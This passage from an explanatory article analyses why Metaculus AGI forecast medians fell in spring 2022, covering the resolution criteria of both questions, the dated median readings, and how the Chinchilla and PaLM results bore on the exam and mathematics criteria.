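# The spring 2022 shifts in Metaculus AGI date forecasts and the resolution criteria behind them

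## The two questions and what would resolve them

Metaculus is a forecasting website where volunteers estimate how likely future events are and when they will happen. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, will arrive. The weak question (number 3479) defines AGI by four fairly modest tests, and the strong question (number 5121) uses four harder ones. In April and May 2022, the median date on the weak question moved more than a decade earlier, within weeks of the research papers on Chinchilla and Gato, from DeepMind, and PaLM, from Google. Chinchilla and PaLM are language models, which learn to predict text. Gato is a single network trained on text, images, video games and robot control at once.

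People still disagree about why the median moved so far. Some think forecasters were responding sensibly to technical news. Others think the median tracked a handful of tests rather than general intelligence, or point to an influx of new forecasters and a change of mood. Some think the correction was foreseeable and late. All of these explanations depend on the details of the resolution criteria, because forecasters were (or should have been) predicting when a specific written list of conditions would be met.

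### From many forecasts to one date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Every question on the site has resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle the answer. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them in different but reasonable ways, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. If the background notes on a question's page conflict with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

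A forecaster answers a question about a date by spreading probability over a range of dates instead of naming one. Metaculus lets the forecaster combine up to five weighted bell-shaped curves and put some probability beyond the end of the range. The range for both AGI questions runs to about 2200, so someone who doubts that AGI will ever come can still take part.

Metaculus then combines the individual forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The result is a probability distribution over dates, and the site reports three points on it. In February 2025, the community prediction on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which is the strong question, gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria by 10 October 2026 (the lower quartile), a 50% chance by 4 April 2030 (the median) and a 75% chance by 18 April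 2038 (the upper quartile). It put a 1.7% chance on dates after 2199. The distribution stretched much further after the median than before it, as expected, since the date could fall far in the future but not in the past. Reporting this forecast as "AGI in 2030" gives the median but omits the range between the quartiles, which was more than eleven years wide.

The midpoint can also move when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Metaculus gives an example with three invented forecasters on a yes-or-no question. Alex puts the chance at 80% and Bailey at 60%, which makes the community prediction 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the prediction drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%.

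Metaculus collects probabilities directly from forecasters, combines them, and scores the forecasters when a question resolves. On a prediction market, by contrast, participants buy and sell shares with real or play money, and the price of a share serves as the probability. Metaculus also differs from an opinion poll, since forecasters report what they expect rather than what they would like, and they build up a record of accuracy. Scoring was a rather weak check on the AGI forecasts in 2022, because neither question had resolved and nobody yet knew who was forecasting them well.

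### The weak question

Anthony (2020) opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. The account very probably belongs to Aguirre. The fullest text is in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy from March 2023. The question's introduction cites surveys in which opinions varied widely. In one, half of the AI researchers gave "high level machine intelligence" at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped that Metaculus forecasters could narrow the range.

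A qualifying system has to pass four tests, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. (That is a little generous. One of the tests is a mark that about three quarters of students miss.)

The conversational test is a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a program and with people and try to tell which is which. The system must "reliably" pass one of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award offered for a program that judges could not distinguish from a human in a text conversation. The criterion doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts, how much the judges know about chatbots, or how often a program has to succeed to count as reliable. Metaculus administrators later narrowed it in a comment. Transcripts of past Loebner contests showed judges putting common-sense puzzles to the chatbots, and the administrators concluded that the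 criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike the questions on an exam, a judge's questions can change to target a weakness the judge has noticed.

The common-sense criterion requires a score of 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous word that readers resolve by knowing how the world works. In the standard example, the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and the task is to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. Anthony named WinoGrande, a large multiple-choice set of such problems, as one acceptable test and allowed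 any comparable set on which people score 90% or more. Each WinoGrande item has two options, so guessing scores about 50%.

In mathematics, the system must match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from roughly 2015 to 2020. In 2016, that required a score of 600. The system receives only images of the exam pages, so it must read the diagrams and typeset formulas as well as solve the problems, and a text-only model cannot meet the criterion. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which limits how much memorising old papers can help. It may include other collections of mathematics problems as long as they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.

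The system must also learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The time limit is the difficult part, because rewards in this game are so rare that a program learning by trial and error can play for a very long time without any sign that it is doing well. Faster hardware does not obviously help, since 100 hours of play at 60 frames per second is 21.6 million frames, whether one copy of the game runs at normal speed or a thousand copies run in parallel.

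Passing three of the four tests earns nothing, and this has a consequence for how the median ought to behave. Write $T_i$ for the date on which some system first meets criterion $i$, and $T$ for the date on which one system meets them all. Then

$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4),$$

and the probability that $T$ falls before any given year is at most the smallest of the four separate probabilities. A forecaster whose median for the hardest criterion is 2040 cannot consistently hold an earlier median for the whole question, whatever the news on the other three. The whole can also lie well behind its parts. If each of four independent criteria had an 80% chance of falling by some year, the chance that all four would fall by then would be only 41%. The real criteria are not independent, since the same advances help with several of them, so the true penalty is smaller than that.

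The single-system clause adds to the delay. Anthony defined an AI system as "a single unified software system" and explained "unified" with examples. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. This was meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, such as a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player behind a common menu, rather than to test introspection as a separate skill. How much integration is enough remains a matter of judgement. A language model that hands the game to a separate module and comments fluently on what the module is doing might satisfy the examples while defeating their purpose.

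At least one forecaster treated the clause as the main obstacle. In a comment on Jotto999's LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (20 May 2022), David Johnston said he had doubted that anyone would try to combine language and game playing in one system. His doubt was about researchers' interests more than their ability. The four skills could all exist years before anyone had a reason to combine them.

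Our World in Data's copy also includes the procedure for settling the question. Either someone directly demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or the developers of an existing system state confidently and credibly that it can meet them. A laboratory could therefore settle the question with a press release, without running all the tests, if people believed it. If they did not, the question's author and two AI experts he chose in good faith would decide by majority vote.

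The resolution date is the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster in May 2022 therefore had to allow for the possibility that a system already publicly described would later be found to qualify.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, who has written several Metaculus questions about AI, wrote the strong question, which opened on 23 August 2020. A complete text is available on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, which mirrors the question as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The strong question's tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", whereas the weak question's tests are meant to be easy for an ordinary graduate.

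Its Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The test is explicitly adversarial, and judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the computer. The criterion still contains the word "reliably", but it accepts a single demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one, as long as Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. The weak question has no such provision.

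The robotics criterion is the only one on either question that requires physical action. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help, given suitable actuators (in practice, robot arms and hands) and instructions written for people. One success is enough here too. A general system might fail because the available robot hands are too clumsy for small parts. A system without much general ability might also pass if its engineers gave it excellent hardware and a great deal of hand-written code for fitting parts together. The single-system clause is the main protection against that.

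The knowledge criterion uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. The system has to reach at least 75% accuracy in every subject and a mean of at least 90%. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 70% in the remaining one would fail despite a mean of 94.6%. A system that scored 89% in every subject would also fail, because its mean would be below 90%.

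For programming, the system must achieve "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, another benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. APPS checks each program against a set of test cases, and strict accuracy gives credit only if the program passes all of them. Top-1 means that the system gets one attempt at each problem. Under top-k accuracy, the system writes k programs and the best one counts, so 90% would be much easier to reach with k = 100.

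Barnett's single-system clause follows Anthony's but changes the examples. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or report progress and identify objects while it builds the car. The resolution procedure differs only in the role of the vote. Manifold's text lists three ways to resolve the question, and the earliest to succeed settles it: a demonstration of all the criteria, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the author and two experts. The vote on the weak question is a way to settle disputes, but this text does not require a disagreement before the committee votes.

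### Which wording stood in spring 2022

Both questions have changed their names. The old web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* preserves the original wording, "first artificial general intelligence system", without "weakly". People who quoted the criteria in 2020 also reproduced a definition of "an artificial general intelligence", where later copies have "AI system". The old address of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* contains the words "stronger operationalization". An operationalization is a measurable stand-in for a vague idea. So the strong question began as a stricter version of a question that was already called AGI.

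By the time of the shift, the unqualified name "AGI" had moved from the easier question to the harder one. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, a chapter on a futurist website that records both questions as of June 2022, gives the easier one's short title as "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known" and the harder one's as "Date of Artificial General Intelligence". Jotto999 had already used the term "weak-AGI question" on 20 May. A reader who came across "the Metaculus AGI question" in 2020 and again in 2022 may therefore have been looking at two different sets of tests.

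The weak question's tests appear to have stayed the same from 2020 to March 2023. The quotations from 2020, Transpolitica's copy from June 2022 and Our World in Data's from March 2023 have the same four criteria with the same thresholds, including the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A copy from February 2026 lacks that limit, so it was removed after March 2023. Easier criteria therefore don't explain the fall in the forecast. Forecasters in April and May 2022 were working from the same thresholds as in 2020, and a system trained on a large archive of SAT papers would not have qualified.

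The strong question's text has changed since it opened in August 2020. The present version refers to MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues released that September, to APPS, which they released in May 2021, and to a "circa-2021" model car. Barnett had found the earlier wording too loose. According to Jotto999, even this question had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, and Barnett proposed ways to clear them up. If Metaculus administrators cannot tell whether a system has met the criteria, they may have to close the question without scoring anyone.

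Barnett's proposal replaced the Turing test criterion with the two-hour adversarial version and rewrote the robotics criterion around the Ferrari model. It also made a single demonstration sufficient for both, to avoid disputes over how many successes count as reliability. The adopted text follows the proposal closely, but it adds a phrase that leaves the quality of the Turing test to the administrators, where Barnett's draft required only that the test be well designed. Transpolitica's copy shows that the revised criteria were in place by June 2022, with the same MMLU and APPS thresholds as Manifold's mirror. The internal dates suggest, but do not prove, that the revision happened in 2021, probably well before the spring shift. Comparing the strong question's median from 2020 to 2022 may therefore mix forecasts made under different rules, a problem the weak question does not have.

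Metaculus is generally wary of such edits. Its administrators may clarify an open question, preferably early in its life, if the change adds detail without substantially altering the meaning. A larger change would penalise people who had forecast under the old text. Barnett's next attempt at a better definition was therefore a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It drops the exams and the model car and tests only conversation. The judges and the human participants must all have an expert understanding of how contemporary AI systems fail, and the program passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The question opened on 19 July 2022, about two months after the Gato paper, so forecasters were not reading it that spring.

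## What the medians did from 2020 to the end of 2022

In early 2020, the median on the weak question was 2050. It fell to 2032 by that August, rose to 2047 by October 2021, and fell again to January 2029 by June 2022. The spring 2022 fall was the second large one in two and a half years, and most of it only returned the median to its August 2020 level.

### Where the readings come from

Most of these dates survive because someone recorded the Metaculus median on a particular day. Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a forecasting post in his newsletter, that the weak question's median had drifted around the 2040s for a year or so and had dropped to 2033 in the past week. The next day, a reader of the newsletter began logging the median in a blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and added entries until December, usually with the time of day.

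The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is the best evidence for the weeks just before the medians fell. It gives medians from about a year earlier of October 2042 on the weak question and mid-2057 on the strong one. The article mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so these medians date from roughly March 2022 at the earliest. The weak question's median was no longer in 2042 by 12 April, so both medians probably date from March or the first days of April.

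On 12 April, Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported that the median for "the first AGI" had moved six years earlier, to 2036. The post didn't name the question, but it was the weak one. Ryan Carey replied that the criteria required one unified system to solve four tasks that were "already almost solved", which hardly fits the strong question's requirement to assemble a model Ferrari. The strong question's median was also much later, at 2045 on 20 April. This figure comes from a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), who had asked in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* what dates alarmed people had in mind. The reply listed the medians and quartiles of both questions.

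It is also unclear which question a LessWrong comment means by "the general AI question", which it puts at June 2036 in July 2022 and July 2043 in September. It must be the strong question, since the weak one's median was March 2029 in early July and 2028 by the end of October. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians for 31 October 2022, the day a large forecasting tournament closed. The strong question's median was then 2040. It was still 2040 in November, when *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) reported that 315 forecasters had contributed to it.

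The table lists these readings alongside the release dates of the three papers. LessWrong users were already linking to the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, on 12 May.

| Date | Weak question | Strong question | Source or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Reply to Leong |
| November 2020 | 2032 | | Reply to Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Reply to Leong |
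| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 29 March 2022 | | | Chinchilla paper |
| 5 April 2022 | | | PaLM paper |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 19 April 2022, 2 pm | November 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*; reply to Gaensbauer |
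| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 12 May 2022 | | | Gato paper |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 | LessWrong comment |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 | LessWrong comment |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
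| November 2022 | | 2040 | Roser |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |

### Before Gato and after it

The weak question's median fell from October 2042 to 9 January 2029. Nearly eleven years of that drop, a little under four fifths, had happened by 21 April 2022, three weeks before the Gato paper. The first six years came within two weeks of the Chinchilla paper and one week of PaLM.

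The median fell by the other three years between 21 April and 19 June. The log has no entries between those dates, so it doesn't show what the median did just before and just after Gato on 12 May. The median was still falling slowly when the gap began, moving one week earlier between 20 and 21 April, so part of the drop may have come before Gato. It could also have risen before Gato and then fallen by more than three years. At least one forecaster, David Johnston, attributed a change in his forecast to Gato. He had doubted that anyone would combine language and game playing in one system, and he said in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that he was at 2034 when the community was at 2042 and moved to 2026 on the Gato news.

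Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) gives an idea of how surprising the later part of the fall was. It asked people to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. It opened more than five weeks before the strong question existed, so it almost certainly used the weak question's definition of AGI. When it closed on 26 April 2022, the community median was May 2035 and the lower quartile was May 2031. The answer was June 2030, so the participants had given less than a 25% chance to a date that early. Some of them may have forecast in 2020 or 2021 and never returned, which would make the group look more surprised than its active members were. In early July, the top forecasters' date was only about fifteen months later than the whole community's.

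Other events in the same weeks may also have moved the medians, so the timing alone doesn't show that the papers caused the shifts. In early April, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions, and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a very pessimistic essay on LessWrong, a site that many Metaculus forecasters read. On 19 April, the day after Alexander's newsletter came out, the weak question's median moved from November to June 2032 in less than three hours, and by the next morning it had moved to February.

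The weak question's median rose by only ten weeks between 19 June and 3 July, then fell to 2028 by the end of October and to October 2027 by 9 December. Most of the year's fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### How much of the fall was a return to 2020

The median rose by about fifteen years between November 2020 and October 2021. It had already fallen by about five years when the papers appeared, and the drop to January 2032 erased the rest of the rise, returning the median almost exactly to its level of late 2020. It fell clearly below its 2020 low only after 21 April, with a final drop of three years. Alexander warned against exaggerating the early part of the fall, since it returned the median to a date it had already reached in 2020, but still called it the sharpest correction in the question's history.

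A median of 2032 meant a wait of about twelve years in November 2020, but less than ten on 21 April 2022. The expected wait halved in April, from about twenty years, then fell by a third over the next two months, to about six and a half years on 19 June.

The median should have risen somewhat during 2021, because each year that passes without a qualifying system shifts that year's probability to later dates. Suppose forecasters had put 5% on the period from November 2020 to October 2021. Once that period passed without a qualifying system, the median would have moved to the 52.5% point of the old distribution. If the distribution held about 2% per year in that region, as it did in April 2022, this would have added a little over one year, leaving nearly all of the fifteen-year rise unexplained. Greg Colbourn, who pointed out the rise in a reply to Leong, asked whether it reflected the lack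 of any GPT-4 announcement.

The early 2020 median of 2050 deserves limited weight. About 20 people were forecasting then, according to The Decoder, so a few new forecasts could have shifted the median by years.

### What a move "by years" means in probability

A fall of ten years sounds like a huge change of opinion. Whether it is one depends on how thinly forecasters have spread their probability around the median. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that a system meets the criteria by date $t$, and $f(t)$ for its slope, the probability per year. The median $M$ is the date at which $F(M) = 0.5$. If news raises the chance of arrival by every date near $M$ by an amount $\Delta p$, the new median $M'$ is the date at which $F(M') + \Delta p = 0.5$. For a small change this gives

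$$M - M' \approx \frac{\Delta p}{f(M)}.$$

With a probability density of 2.5% per year, a rise of 15 percentage points in cumulative probability moves the median six years earlier, or twelve years earlier if the density is half that.

The quartiles from 20 April 2022 give actual densities for this formula. On the weak question they were 2026, 2032 and 2044. A quarter of the probability lay in the six years before the median, about 4.2% per year, and another quarter in the twelve years after it, about 2.1% per year. The strong question's quartiles were 2032, 2045 and 2067, or about 1.9% per year before the median and 1.1% after. News that raised the probability by 10 points would therefore have moved the weak median about two and a half years earlier and the strong median about five years earlier.

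For larger moves, reading the change off the distribution is safer than using the density at a single point. In March, the forecasters as a group gave a 50% chance that the weak question's criteria would be met by October 2042. On 20 April, assuming an even spread between the quartiles, they gave a little over a 70% chance of that happening by the same date. The median's fall of nearly eleven years therefore corresponds to a rise of 21 or 22 percentage points in that probability, which is a large update but much less dramatic than "the timeline halved".

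The later fall looks bigger on this scale. On 20 April the forecasters gave roughly a 37% chance that the criteria would be met by January 2029, and by 19 June they gave 50%, a rise of about 13 points. In years, the fall before 21 April was more than three times as large as the fall after it. In probability it was less than twice as large, because the later move passed through years where the forecasters had packed their probability more tightly. (The two rises concern different target dates, so the comparison is only rough.)

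The strong question shows the opposite effect. Its median fell about twelve years between March and 20 April, more than the weak question's did, yet the chance of arrival by mid-2057 rose by only about 14 percentage points. Its later move from June 2036 to July 2043 represents a similar change in probability, if the April densities still held. A median in such a flat part of a distribution can move several years on fairly little news, or because a few forecasters with different views joined. By the same arithmetic, the weak question's nine-month overnight slide on 19 April amounted to only two or three percentage points.

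### Did the decline begin in December 2021?

If the strong question's median began falling before any of the three papers appeared, they could not have started its decline. In 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, which included a plot of that median, described its shape as an upside-down V. The commenter saw the date move later through all of 2021, then drop steeply from about December 2021. A turn in February 2022 or later would have made sense to the commenter because of Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and others, but they could not think of anything comparable from December.

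Another commenter answered that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, since the median date was sometimes later in early 2022 than it had been in late 2021. The same person suggested growing attention to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a possible cause. Someone else read the plot as a single steep drop in early 2022 with slow drifts on either side, rather than a V.

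There is a good reason to prefer that last reading, or at least to distrust the date of the V. Suppose a median stays level for a long time, drops overnight, and then stays level for one more year. A least-squares fit of two joined straight lines has to cover the sudden drop with a gradual slope in the second line, which puts the joint six months before the drop. If the median was rising beforehand, the joint still comes too early, though by less. A sharp fall in April 2022, seen from the spring of 2023, could therefore look like a decline that began around the end of 2021.

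The dated readings suggest that both sides were partly right. The strong question's median fell 21 years between about March and July 2022, from mid-2057 to 2045 and then to June 2036, so a very large part of the decline came after December, whatever happened that month. Roser also dates a shortening of about a decade to the spring. But the weak question's median had already fallen from 2047 to 2042 between October 2021 and March 2022, before Chinchilla. At the April densities, those five years correspond to about 10 points. Before the spring papers, either something had begun to move the weak question's forecasters or the forecasters themselves had begun to change.

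## How PaLM and Chinchilla bore on the language, mathematics and exam criteria

Forecasters may have moved their dates in April 2022 because two research papers, published a week apart, brought the written criteria closer to being met. The papers' models, Chinchilla and PaLM, are language models, so their results bear directly only on tests that a program can take as text. These are the Winograd schemas and part of the SAT mathematics criterion on the weak question, and the MMLU exams and APPS programming problems on the strong question. Published scores show how far models were from each threshold in March 2022 and how much the two papers narrowed the gap.

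### How to spend a training budget

The text that a language model learns to predict is split into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The cost of training depends mainly on the number of parameters, $N$ (the numbers that training adjusts), and the number of tokens the model reads, $D$. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is

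$$C \approx 6ND.$$

With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Before 2022, most laboratories chose the larger model. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a laboratory with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion or 530 billion parameters.

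Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training text. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest prediction error at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. For each budget, the error fell and then rose as size increased, and the best size was the one with the lowest error. If the best size grows as $C^a$, where $C$ is compute, these two methods put $a$ at 0.50 and 0.49, while Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 means that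 when compute quadruples, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should both double.

The third method fitted a formula to the final error, or loss, of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from size to text, or back, no longer helps. That happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, which gives

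$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The fitted values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, are close to each other, so both exponents are near one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would be the same at every compute budget. In practice, the ratio is about 20 to 1.

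DeepMind tested the rule against Gopher, its own model from December 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had read 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, their costs were

$$\text{Gopher: } 6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.0 \times 10^{23},$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: } 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}.$$

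By this estimate, training Chinchilla took about 17% more computation than training Gopher, because Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on 4.7 times as much text. The difference is within the method's margin of error. Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed count for Gopher was $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the two models took about the same amount of computation to train.

The published coefficients ($E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$) imply that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its limited text added about 0.25 to its loss, while its limited size added about 0.05. For Chinchilla, which was smaller but trained on more text, the penalties were about 0.16 and 0.08, a lower total. By the same formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would do only about as well as Chinchilla.

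The comparison included only two full-scale runs, and some of Chinchilla's lead came from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The 20-to-1 ratio doesn't always hold either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. But whatever the exact ratio, the largest models of 2021 had clearly been trained on too little text.

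### Why a training rule changes expected dates

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tests DeepMind tried, including 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a mixed collection of language problems. The improvement came from better use of training compute rather than preparation for a particular exam, so forecasters had reason to expect earlier success on almost any text-based test.

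How much earlier depends on how fast budgets grow. Suppose training budgets grow by a factor $g$ each year, and the new rule reaches a given level of performance with $1/s$ of the compute. The date for that level then moves earlier by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln g}.$$

If training compute doubles every year and the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, the forecast date moves two years earlier. The reduction grows with the compute budget, because the older rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gets further from the best split as models get larger. Distant forecast dates should therefore move more than near ones.

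But the Chinchilla finding could also justify a later date for forecasters who expect general intelligence to arrive when models reach a certain number of parameters, perhaps by analogy with the brain. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training it optimally would take 21 trillion tokens and $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about seventy times as many. They also warned that such models would need far more text than anyone was using. The Metaculus criteria are mostly test scores, though, so the relevant measure is the score a model can reach with a given amount of compute.

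### Chinchilla and the MMLU exams

Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with five example questions in the prompt. Gopher had scored 60.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) 43.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reported that online workers without special training scored 34.5% and estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. The expert estimate used 95th-percentile marks on the original exams where these were available and educated guesses elsewhere.

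The paper also compared Chinchilla's MMLU score with predictions that 73 competitive forecasters had made in 2021. Their average forecast for the best score was 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat the 2023 figure by 4.2 points, fifteen months early. This is some of the best evidence that the April shift was reasonable, because skilled forecasters had underestimated progress on exactly the kind of test in the strong question. Part of the surprise predated Chinchilla, however, since Gopher had already passed the June 2022 figure in December 2021.

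The strong question requires a mean of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer errors than Gopher, but a qualifying system would have to make less than a third as many as Chinchilla. Chinchilla reached 75% in 29 subjects, up from 12 for Gopher, but did little better than guessing in several of the other 28. It scored 31.0% in abstract algebra, 31.9% in high-school mathematics, 32.0% in college mathematics and 33.3% in formal logic. In college mathematics and formal logic, it did worse than Gopher. Training on more text had helped a great deal with law, history and medicine, but hardly at all with the subjects most likely to keep a system from meeting the criterion.

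### PaLM and mathematics

Google announced PaLM a week later. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, described a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips at once. The training text included web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. With a few examples in the prompt, PaLM did better than earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. Its average score on a set of BIG-bench tasks rose with the logarithm of model size and showed no sign of levelling off.

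Google had not trained PaLM according to Chinchilla's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about PaLM's size needs 11 trillion tokens of text and roughly sixty times the compute used for Gopher, and PaLM was trained on far less text than that. Together, the two papers made a better case for earlier dates than either did alone, because PaLM showed that larger models were still improving and Chinchilla showed that a model trained with as much compute as PaLM could be better still.

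PaLM's best-known result was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each showing the intermediate steps, PaLM solved 58% of the problems. Children aged 9 to 12 average about 60%. The earlier record, 55%, belonged to a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained on 7,500 of these problems and connected to a calculator and a separate program for checking answers. PaLM beat it with eight examples, and could use the same parameters to translate, write code or answer questions about history. This mattered more than the three-point gain because the Metaculus questions require a single system.

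PaLM did worse on harder mathematics. MATH is a set of about 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems, many of them at competition level. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports that PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH with four examples in the prompt, compared with an earlier published best of 6.9%. OpenAI's publicly available davinci-002 scored 19.1% when the same group tested it.

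The SAT falls somewhere between GSM8K and MATH in difficulty, and neither the Chinchilla nor the PaLM team reported an SAT score, so forecasters had to judge how far the models were from the 75th percentile. One reason for optimism was that PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 4.1% to 33.0% to 56.5% (the last without a calculator) as the model grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. However, Chinchilla's score of 31.9% in high-school mathematics gave reason for pessimism.

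The optimist was soon proved right. At the end of June, Lewkowycz and colleagues published Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% when it produced 64 answers and chose the most common one. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) reports that GPT-4 later did well on SAT mathematics and far better than its predecessor.

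Minerva had no obvious effect on the weak question's median date, which moved ten weeks later between 19 June and 3 July. A few days may have been too short for forecasters to react, or they may have been expecting such a result since April. But if news about the criteria was driving the median, one would expect the year's biggest advance on school mathematics to affect it.

Two other parts of the SAT criterion were no closer to being met. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, but Chinchilla and PaLM accepted only text. It must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages and books, which could easily include ten or more old exams. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that larger datasets need extra care to keep test questions out of the training text. Their scaling rule calls for much more training text,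 so it made the SAT criterion a little harder to satisfy, or at least to verify.

### The WinoGrande threshold was already behind

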